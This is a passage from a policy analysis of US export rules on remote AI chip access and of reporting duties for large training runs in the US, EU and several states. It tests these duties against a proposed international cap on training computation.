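This part of the rule addresses smuggling as well as renting. A license application lets officials examine a company such as Megaspeed before it receives tens of thousands of chips, instead of trying to find the chips afterward. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system. These threats could give Singapore and Malaysia a reason to cooperate, although neither has promised to enforce the American rule.

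### Data centers in the United States

The rule apparently does not apply to data centers in the United States. It requires a license for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of chips to a data center in Texas is none of these. BIS also describes its targets as "overseas" and "foreign" data centers. So when BIS requires the license for "data centers, wherever located", it most likely means that the rule covers friendly countries such as Japan as well as the five countries with a high risk of diversion.

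So a Chinese company can apparently still rent thousands of H100s in Texas without a license, unless another restriction applies. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company, but not the customers of independent Asian providers.

The table applies the November rule to several hypothetical arrangements.

| Arrangement | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A data center in Japan buys chips to rent 5,000 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent | Yes |
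| The same data center rents that company 500 H100s and has no other Chinese customers | No, about 7.9 million TPP |
| The same data center provides 5,000 H100s for a Chinese retailer's product recommendations | No |
| A Malaysian company buys H100s to serve Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the country |
| An American company ships H100s to its own data center in Malaysia and has no Chinese customers | No, if the required reports are filed |
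| A data center in Texas rents 5,000 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent | Apparently not |
| A data center in France rents 50,000 H100s to a French developer | No |

### Capacity instead of training

The rule requires a license for computing capacity but does not require anyone to report a training run. BIS hopes to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models and says it also wants to limit their ability to run them, so it does not need to know which a customer is doing. Officials can compare the number and type of chips with the threshold, which avoids the problem that reinforcement learning creates for classifiers.

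Officials should learn from a license application which Chinese company wants the computing power, where the data center is and roughly how many chips are involved. The application will not show how many operations the customer later performs or how many of those go into a single model. The training reports proposed in 2024 would at least have included an estimate of the operations in each training run.

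BIS could make such information a condition of individual licenses, since it considers each application separately. It might, for example, approve 5,000 H100s for a Chinese bank and require the data center to report any large training run. Whether officials will do this is unknown. If they refuse most applications, they will have few licenses to attach such conditions to, and they will learn little about what the rejected customers do with other chips.

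The new rule also removed an older link between export law and the size of training runs. When BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November, it deleted the control on model weights, which had a threshold of 10^26 training operations. BIS had never enforced that control, so no reporting was lost. But chip speed now determines whether a data center's customers trigger a license requirement.

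### Arguments over the November rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, calls the rule an important step that will help protect America's lead in AI. He adds that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

BIS describes the rule as a logical extension of existing controls. A Chinese company that rents a whole data center in Malaysia gets almost the same benefit as one that owns it, but before the rule, the chips required a license only if the company owned the data center. This is a strong argument for applying the rule to large, long-term rentals such as ByteDance's. It is weaker for a company that rents 800 chips for a month and whose access the provider can cut off at any time.

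The rule's effect will depend on how officials decide license applications. They have promised to consider applications for remote access case by case, even for Blackwell chips that they would not allow into China, and could approve many rentals or almost none under the same rule. A generous licensing policy with reporting conditions would be close to the controlled access that Egan and Heim recommended in 2023, while routinely refusing licenses would resemble the ban they opposed.

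Some of the criticism concerns who wrote the rule. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS has the specialists who answer companies' questions and process applications, so a rule written elsewhere may have more practical problems, possibly including the unclear method of counting customers.

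China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Data center operators bear much of the practical burden, because they have to investigate corporate parents in several countries, watch for changes in ownership and decide which sites count as linked. The largest providers already have staff for this work, but a small operator in Thailand may find it simpler to refuse any customer with a Chinese connection, including many that BIS would have allowed.

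### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to American export rules. BIS could then require a license for the access itself, instead of relying on the export or transfer of the chips.

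This matters most for data centers in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology sees the bill as an attempt to bring some foreign use of American-hosted computing power under export law. If it passed, BIS could require a license before a Chinese company rented 5,000 H100s in Texas. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling rentals abroad than its present method, which companies might challenge in court.

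The bill would let BIS decide how to use its new power. BIS might apply the 12,000,000 TPP threshold to American data centers or set one based on the total operations a customer performs. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that providers would have to do more know-your-customer checks in either case. Wise (2026), a partner at the law firm Crowell, likewise tells companies to prepare for customer verification and for records of individual transactions.

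People disagree about how much the bill's reference to cloud services should cover. Renting a thousand chips clearly counts. But a foreigner who uses an American company's accounting program or chatbot through a browser also has remote access to American technology, and many ordinary products are subject to export rules even though most need no license. Wise expects the bill to affect cloud providers, data center operators and "technology platforms offering remote computing capabilities", which could mean a few companies or very many. A definition limited to rented chips would leave out Chinese companies that use a finished American model, while a broad one would give BIS authority over much of the software industry.

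BIS could exempt ordinary services in its regulations, as it does with ordinary goods, but companies would still have to trust future officials to keep the exemptions. The American Action Forum, a think tank, said an earlier version of the bill would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment and AI, but would probably also limit innovation in the United States. It asked lawmakers to weigh the two effects.

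The Senate has a companion bill, S. 3519. Mondaq names its backers as the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. Neither chamber's version appears to have passed the Senate by early December 2026. The November rule may have made the bill seem less urgent, since the rule deals with the Asian rentals that had attracted the most attention, but it mostly does not affect Chinese customers of data centers in the United States.

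## Reports from AI developers and owners of computing clusters

An American company that trains a model in its own data center has no cloud provider to report it and needs no export license for its chips, so a government that wants to know about the training run has to ask the company. Section 4.2(a) of Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models and from owners of large computing clusters.

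### The survey of January 2024

The duty applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Developers would report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against attack. They would also report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behavior. Cluster owners would report each cluster's location and computing power.

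Section 4.2(b) of the order (Federal Register 2023) set interim thresholds. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. At 50 percent utilization, about 12 H100s could reach the lower threshold in 100 days, so a university biology department might have had to report. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, the same as the order used for foreign cloud customers.

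BIS sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, three days before the department published its proposal on cloud customers. The proposal never took effect, but BIS did collect information through the survey. BIS sent the survey only to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, so a developer unknown to BIS would not have received one.

### Quarterly notices

In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring developers and cluster owners to report to it directly every quarter. The proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), covered American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and any individual in the United States. A British subsidiary of an American company appears to fall outside that definition, so a corporate group might have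 argued that the subsidiary, not the parent, conducted a run.

Two activities would trigger a notice. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the cluster's speed, so a developer could not avoid reporting by training slowly on fewer chips, as a foreign cloud customer could have done under the order's interim definition. The second was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links above 300 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. It planned a separate survey for biological models.

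BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning (adapting a finished model) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The definition probably also covers the practice answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning, although BIS did not mention them.

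A notice due on April 15 would list all reportable activity the company planned to carry out up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

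A company could still finish a run before BIS heard of it. If it decided on April 20 to train for 60 days starting on May 1, its next notice would be due on July 15, about two weeks after the run ended. That would probably be rare, because developers usually reserve thousands of chips well in advance.

More surprisingly, BIS did not list the total number of operations among the topics its questions had to cover. The company would report that a run was above 10^26 operations, and BIS could ask for the total, but the draft did not require it to. An official would need that figure to compare the notice with any other record.

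BIS expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies, all large, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold.

### The Defense Production Act

The legal basis for these reports was the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University describes as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defense. The cloud proposal relied on emergency powers over foreign transactions, which would not have covered an American company training its own models.

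The act lets the government study whether American industry can support national defense. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software would build these models into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could make the models, whether the models were reliable and how well the companies protected them. This reasoning fits a count of developers and clusters fairly well, but it is more strained for tests of whether a model can copy itself, although BIS also said that industry had to prepare for adversaries who misuse such models.

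The act also lets officials check a report by inspecting a company's books, records and premises and by taking sworn testimony. BIS did not propose routine inspections, and its draft addressed incomplete answers, not false ones. But a company that lied would still have risked an official asking for its training logs.

BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as unfinished. The entry is based on a copy from November 2024 and may be out of date, but BIS has had little reason to finish the rule since the revocation. BIS had also relied on an older order that delegates powers under the Defense Production Act, so a later administration might revive the survey without a new law on AI, provided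 Congress keeps the relevant parts of the act in force.

No binding federal duty to report large training runs appears to have replaced it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. Participation is voluntary, and models are selected by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, not by the size of the training run. The order also bars agencies from imposing licensing or advance clearance on AI products, according to Defense One (2026). Congress had not created a reporting duty either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

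### The European Union

The broadest reporting duty now in force comes from the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is classed as having "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. About 1,170 H100s at 50 percent utilization could reach that total in 100 days, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million. The duty to report falls on the "provider", the company that offers the model under its own name, and not on the company that rents out the chips.

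The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, a law firm's guide, reads this as requiring notice before training if the developer can reasonably foresee the total compute. According to the guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers can foresee it because training a large model involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A developer that books its chips in January for a run in March should therefore report in January.

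According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must also document the computing resources and energy used in training, and give the Commission this documentation on request. Officials can compare the two figures as a simple check, because a developer that understated its computing operations but reported its true electricity use would appear to have trained very inefficiently. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

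If a developer files nothing, the Commission may still notice the model and classify it as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. This is a reasonable safeguard for a model on sale, but it comes after training has finished, and it gives officials little information about a model that took a great deal of computation but performs poorly.

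Two limits on the duty mean that some large runs can go unreported. First, it applies only to models placed on the EU market. These can include a model a company uses internally, if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union, but a model that a company in Texas keeps for its own research may never count as placed on the market. Second, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. It could thus add almost 10^25 operations to a model that had taken 3 × 10^25 without having to give notice.

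### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws have a higher threshold, require less information about training, and mainly concern safety practices. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a report on its website by the time it releases such a model. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, but not the number of operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic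 risk. Every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. This summary might reveal an unreleased model, but only after the company had trained it.

Anyone can see that a released model has no report, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it needed one, because only the developer knows whether training took 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. An employee may also report a violation, but the law's own whistleblower protection covers only staff who deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

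California's legislature seems to have foreseen the difficulty. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, with a preference for definitions that people outside the company can verify.

New York's RAISE Act comes closest to requiring a report before training, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses California's thresholds for computing operations and revenue. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

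The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its contacts and its owners. A privately held developer has to list every person or entity with a stake of at least 5 percent. This is stricter than the 2024 cloud proposal, which counted only individuals and started at 25 percent. The developer renews the statement every two years or when something material changes. But the statement doesn't cover individual training runs or give their size or date, though the office may add further reporting requirements.

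The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so journalists and competitors can point out a missing name. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, which is trivial compared with the roughly $56 million cost of renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones.

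Illinois's law, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of developers' compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit obligations begin a year after the law takes effect. An auditor with access to a developer's records could discover an unreported model, but auditors may not reconstruct training totals, since the law is about safety procedures.

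A federal standard could displace some of these duties. In December 2025, Trump directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on such a standard. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* specifies that the standard would override conflicting state laws.

None of these laws requires the owner of a computing cluster to report it.

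### Who owns the machines

Whether anyone could confirm a developer's report depends on where it trains. Epoch AI's data on the main American developers, together with the reported rentals by ByteDance, give this picture:

| Developer | Machines | Outside company that could notice a run |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Mainly Google's own, some rented from SpaceX | SpaceX, for the rented part |
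| Meta | Mainly its own | Usually none |
| SpaceX | Mainly its own | Usually none |
| OpenAI | Almost all rented | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Almost all rented, including a campus Amazon built for it | Amazon, Google, SpaceX, CoreWeave |
| ByteDance | Some rented in Southeast Asia | Aolani, if the planned cluster goes ahead |

Two of the five American developers depend almost entirely on other companies' chips, and three can carry out very large training runs without a cloud provider. xAI, now part of SpaceX, trained Grok 4 on its own cluster in Memphis. The share of frontier training done on rented machines is uncertain because Epoch AI's estimates cover all of a developer's computing, not just training.

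A developer can lease chips or only the building that houses them. Amazon owns the chips on the Indiana campus that Anthropic apparently uses, so it can measure their activity. When a developer installs its own chips in a leased building, the landlord may see little more than the electricity bill.

### Comparing two reports

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and when, but not how much of that use went into training one model, which the developer does know. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that developers disclose a run's expected start and end dates and its expected computation, either publicly or to trusted parties such as their own governments. An official could compare the dates and the amount of computation with a provider's records.

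In the earlier example of 25,000 H100s rented for 120 days, the bill alone is consistent with anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the developer reports that it used 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, and that the main run took 100 days and experiments took the other 20. The run then comes to about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. But suppose the provider's network records show the regular traffic pattern of a single run for all 120 days. At the same utilization, that would be about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. The official can then ask the developer about those 20 days, for which it may have a good explanation, such as a second model that it trained in the same way.

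For smaller customers, the comparison can rule out a training run above the threshold. Even at its full 8-bit speed, an H100 needs about 14 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer that rented 10 million hours and used no other chips cannot have crossed the threshold.

The provider cannot confirm that the developer used no other chips, because the developer may have split the run between, say, Oracle and CoreWeave. If the developer's report names both sites, the official knows to add together the computing done at each. If the report leaves one out, the official can find it only if providers also list their largest customers. Such lists would be even better at exposing missing reports, because an official would only have to look for large customers who had filed nothing.

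The two rules proposed in 2024 would rarely have given BIS reports on the same training run from both the cloud provider and the developer, because cloud providers would have reported foreign customers and the quarterly notices would have come from Americans. For a run by OpenAI on Oracle's machines, BIS would have received OpenAI's notice and Oracle's report of the cluster, but no record from Oracle of what OpenAI had used. To get such records, BIS would have had to extend the cloud reports to American customers. Without them, it could still have checked whether the cluster was fast enough for the run, and asked who was using a huge cluster that no developer had mentioned.

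A cloud provider's records are also less independent than a bank's, because some providers have a stake in the customers they would report on. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Still, a false report would require employees at both the provider and the developer to stay silent, and the provider could face penalties for a training run that earned it only rental fees.

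When Meta or SpaceX trains on its own cluster, the developer's report and the cluster owner's report come from the same company, so officials would need a record from somebody else. The chip seller's invoices would show how much hardware the company had, much as Nvidia's sales records helped investigators examine Megaspeed, and the electric utility could confirm when the hardware was running. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so the invoices for those would have to come from the manufacturers.

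## Testing the reports against an international cap on training

Governments designed the customer checks, export rules and developers' reports for other purposes. But states that agreed on an international cap on training would probably turn to these measures first, because the legal texts are already written and companies have begun to comply with some of them. The number of forbidden training runs the measures would reveal depends on the level of the cap, who trains the model and whose chips they use.

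Proposals for such a cap date back to at least 2023, when Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* called for a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets exact limits and defines what counts toward them, so the reports can be tested against it.

### The limits in the draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also cap post-training, which means training a model further after its main training, at 10^23 operations. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement would also count as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and developers had put many of them online for anyone to download. The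 agreement could not stop people from using those models, but the lower limit on post-training would stop them from making large changes to the models.

Under the draft, developers would count either the operations they perform or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Each 8-bit operation would count in full, so a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would reach the limit in about half the time. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training, but the definition leaves unclear whether that includes the operations a model uses to write practice answers during reinforcement learning.

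A run above 10^24 operations could be legal, because the technical body administering the agreement could exempt certain uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An inspector who found a run of 3 × 10^24 operations would still have to check whether it was exempt.

The same team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains its choice of numbers in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, and afterward it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Developers can estimate training computation in advance, but nobody knows how much a dangerous model would take. The team therefore proposes a limit well below the computation used to train the largest existing models, though it calls even this a gamble.

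A higher limit would be easier to enforce. MIRI pointed out that 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 operations are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24, but gave this little weight. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling. Biden's AI order, the quarterly notices that BIS proposed in 2024 and the laws of California and New York all use 10^26. Limits of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations would require very different kinds of monitoring.

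### Training just under the export threshold

A Chinese customer can rent 757 H100s from one data center without crossing the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule. Suppose a Chinese developer uses all 757 for a single training run with 16-bit numbers. An H100 can perform 989 trillion such operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster delivers:

757 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

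That is about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. The table shows how long the cluster would take to reach each cap at this rate. It also gives the times for 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization, which Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates and call realistic but optimistic. The cost is for the slower case, at $2 per chip-hour.

| Cap | 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization | 8-bit numbers, 50 percent utilization | Rental cost |
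|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 39 days | 15 days | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | 13 months | 5 months | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 10.6 years | 4.2 years | $140 million |

Under a cap of 10^24, the export threshold is far too high, because the developer could break the cap in less than six weeks without anyone needing a license. To require a license for every 100-day run of that size, BIS would have to lower the threshold to about 4.6 million TPP, or 293 H100s. For runs lasting up to a year, the threshold would have to be about 1.3 million TPP.

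The threshold suits a cap of 10^25 fairly well. A developer using just less computing power than the threshold would need about a year to reach the cap, or five months under the more optimistic assumptions. Few companies would want to wait that long for a model their competitors could train in weeks.

The threshold is stricter than a cap of 10^26 operations requires, because a data center at the threshold would take about a decade to reach the cap, and nobody would plan a training run that long. A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 H100s, or 463 million TPP, which is nearly 40 times the threshold. Officials who cared only about this cap could ignore most of the data centers that now need a license.

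Scher and colleagues would require the owner of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to keep them in a facility open to inspection. The November threshold allows about 47 times as much computing power. At the faster speed, 16 H100s take two years to reach 10^24 operations. MIRI considers a run of that length unprecedented and thinks somebody might detect it.

A different difficulty is that any large data center could exceed the strictest cap, 10^24 operations, between two visits by an inspector. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could reach that total in 1.2 days, and 100,000 in less than three hours. An inspector could use a list of such data centers to decide where to look, but not to establish whether a violation had occurred. The list would be more useful under a cap of 10^26, because 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would take almost ten months to reach the cap,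 and an inspector who visited every few months could catch the run before it finished.

### Why a fixed number ages

A cap is meant to limit what models can do, but better model designs, training methods and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that this amount falls by a factor of three each year.

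At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in a little over two years. One that takes 10^26 would fall to the same level in just over four. Repeating the calculation for the 757 H100s shows how quickly a threshold can lose its margin of safety:

| Years from now | Operations for what takes 10^26 today | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 10.6 years |
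| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 143 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 48 days |

The developer in the last row would have a model of the kind the cap was meant to prevent, without breaking a cap of 10^26 or even 10^25. It would not have needed an export license, and no report would have been required.

The strict cap also allows more capable models over time, as training becomes more efficient. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and a developer could reach the same ability with 10^24 about 15 months later. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one to two years after publication. By then, 10^24 operations would achieve what had taken between 3 and 9 × 10^24 when MIRI chose the cap.

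The threefold rate is uncertain. MIRI believes more recent data show a much faster decline. If the true rate were tenfold a year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take two years instead of four. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own. That is almost two years of average progress, and regulators might have little warning of the next such invention.

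In response, Scher and colleagues propose banning research on more efficient training methods and allowing runs above 10^22 operations to use only techniques on an approved list. If this succeeded, a fixed threshold would become outdated much more slowly. But the restrictions would also make the agreement harder to negotiate and to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary computers may be able to make progress that no cloud provider would notice.

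The alternative is to keep lowering the limit. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that meets regularly, and cite the EU, where the European Commission can revise the threshold in the AI Act without a full vote of Parliament.

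Al Ramiah and colleagues propose basing changes to the cap on a broad set of tests of new models. The panel would adjust the cap when a new model matched earlier ones with less computation. If a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations did as well as models trained with 10^25, the panel might cut a cap of 10^25 to about a third of that. The proposal includes a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

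Each time the cap was lowered, it would apply to smaller customers. A provider watching for customers spending $140 million would, after two years of threefold annual progress, have to watch for those spending about $16 million. A reporting duty with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover these customers, so legislators would have to tie the duty to the cap or amend it each time the cap changed.

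### Six training runs

The measures also differ in whose training they cover. To compare them, suppose a developer trains a model on 60,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, for 60 days. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, the run takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds all three caps.

The table assumes that the 2024 cloud proposal and the quarterly notices for American developers had taken effect, with the interim thresholds from Biden's AI order.

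| Training run | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 rule | Developers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer rents chips in Texas from an American provider | Yes. The provider reports the customer, the dates and the estimated operations. | No. The chips stay in the United States. | To the EU, if the developer will offer the model there |
| The same developer rents from the provider's Irish subsidiary | Probably not. Foreign subsidiaries are exempt unless they count as resellers. | Only if the developer is Chinese, and then only its computing capacity | To the EU, on the same condition |
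| An American developer rents chips in Texas | No. The customer is American. | No. The chips stay in the United States. | To BIS, and to the EU on the same condition |
| An American developer uses its own cluster at home | No. There is no provider. | No. The chips stay in the United States. | To BIS, including the cluster, and to the EU on the same condition |
| A Chinese developer rents American chips from an independent Malaysian provider | No. The provider is foreign and owns its chips. | In part. A license application shows the developer and its capacity, but not the run. | To the EU, on the same condition |
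| A Chinese developer uses Chinese chips at home | No. There is no American provider. | No. BIS has no shipment to license. | To the EU, on the same condition |

A cloud provider would clearly have to report the run in only one of the six cases. The second case differs from that one only in the company that signs the contract, and this does not affect how dangerous the model is. An export official might tolerate this gap in reporting, because a separate rule covers Chinese customers abroad. An inspector enforcing a cap would have no such rule to fall back on if the customer were French or Indian.

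In the fifth case, it makes little difference whether the Chinese developer rents or owns the chips, because exporters need a license for those shipments too, as BIS confirmed in May 2026. Either way, officials would learn about the hardware before the developer used it but would not learn what the developer did with it.

The EU's duty could apply to all six developers, because it depends on where they offer the model, not where they train it. That makes it the closest of these measures to what a cap requires. But it doesn't cover models that developers keep to themselves, and a cap would restrict the training of those models too. A Chinese company that trained a model in China for its own research would have no duty to report to any foreign government.

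Fewer reporting rules would cover smaller runs. A run using 6,000 H100s for the same 60 days would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the thresholds of both American proposals. That leaves only the EU's duty and, for Chinese customers abroad, the November rule. A run using 600 H100s would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations and still violate the draft agreement, but no developer or provider in the table would have to report it. The developer's capacity would also be below the November threshold. BIS might learn of the chips from a license application if the data center were in Malaysia or another country where nearly all shipments need a license, but the application would give it no reason to suspect a forbidden run.

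Even a reporting threshold that matches the cap may be too high. If the cap were 10^26 operations, American developers that obeyed it would never have to send BIS a quarterly notice about a training run, because the duty to report also starts at 10^26. A developer that broke the cap would have to report its own violation. With a lower threshold, honest developers would regularly report legal runs, and officials could investigate those that came close to the cap. Scher and colleagues propose that reporting start at a hundredth of the cap.

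The reports would also have to arrive sooner. The 60,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations after about 12 hours, 10^25 after five days and 10^26 after seven weeks. The 2024 proposal gave American providers 15 days after a transaction to report it. If the developer signed the contract and started training on the same day, a report filed on the last permitted day would arrive in time to enforce a cap of 10^26, but about ten days too late for a cap of 10^25 and two weeks too late for one of 10^24.

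### What a cap would require in addition

A cap would require reports on all customers, including those in the provider's own country. Providers would not have to investigate customers who rented too few chip-hours to break the cap even at peak speed, because those customers could not have broken it on that provider's machines alone. For H100s at $2 per chip-hour, this would exclude customers who spend less than about $280,000 under a cap of 10^24 operations, or $28 million under a cap of 10^26.

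A reporting threshold at a hundredth of the cap would lower these figures to $2,800 and $280,000. Officials could probably handle reports on every customer who spends $280,000 on a cluster suited to training. At $2,800, they would also receive reports about students and small companies worldwide, most of whom never train anything large. Customers' declarations and automatic classifiers could reduce the number of these reports.

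Providers' reports alone would not be enough, even for rented chips. For example, the draft allows a developer with approval to use 5 × 10^23 operations to train a new model from scratch, but not to train an existing one further. The provider sees the same number of chip-hours in both cases. Only the developer's code and data, or the finished model, would reveal the difference, so Scher and colleagues require developers to show inspectors the code and data before training starts.

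Developers that own their chips would have to register them. Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to list every cluster of more than 16 H100s within its borders, and would update the list at least every 90 days. The list would include the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Domestic authorities could compare the list with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies.

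A lower cap requires a more complete register. At 40 percent utilization, a developer needs about 8,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in a year, but only about 80 to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers with around 10,000 H100s, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI acknowledges that its own limit of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

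Providers outside the United States would need the same duties as American ones. The November rule can impose conditions on a Malaysian data center because it uses American chips, but only China could require reports from a Chinese data center that uses Chinese chips. The draft therefore makes each state responsible for every developer and data center within its territory, whatever chips they use. States that stayed out would find it hard to buy chips from member states. Their companies could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor the work. Scher and colleagues consider banning such rentals as a further step.

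Somebody would have to add up the reports from different providers, since developers often rent from several. Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations and a developer performs 4 × 10^24 with each of three providers, all to train the same model. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the cap, although each provider sees less than half the permitted amount. All three would report the developer if the reporting threshold were 10^24, but none would if they had to report only customers who exceeded the cap.

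To combine the three reports, officials would need a common way to identify the developer, including its subsidiaries, and a name or number for each model. The providers can identify the developer from their customer checks, but the developer would have to supply the model names or numbers. Its own report should also account for all the computing that the providers billed. Without this information, officials might add together three unrelated projects and accuse the developer of a violation.

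The three providers might also be in three countries. Each government could then hold a report that looked harmless by itself, so a cap requires governments to share their reports, which they may not agree to do. In the draft, a central technical body collects the declarations and inspection results and passes them all, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A less ambitious agreement might share only the developer's name, the dates, the chip type and the chip-hours, which would be enough to calculate a rough total.

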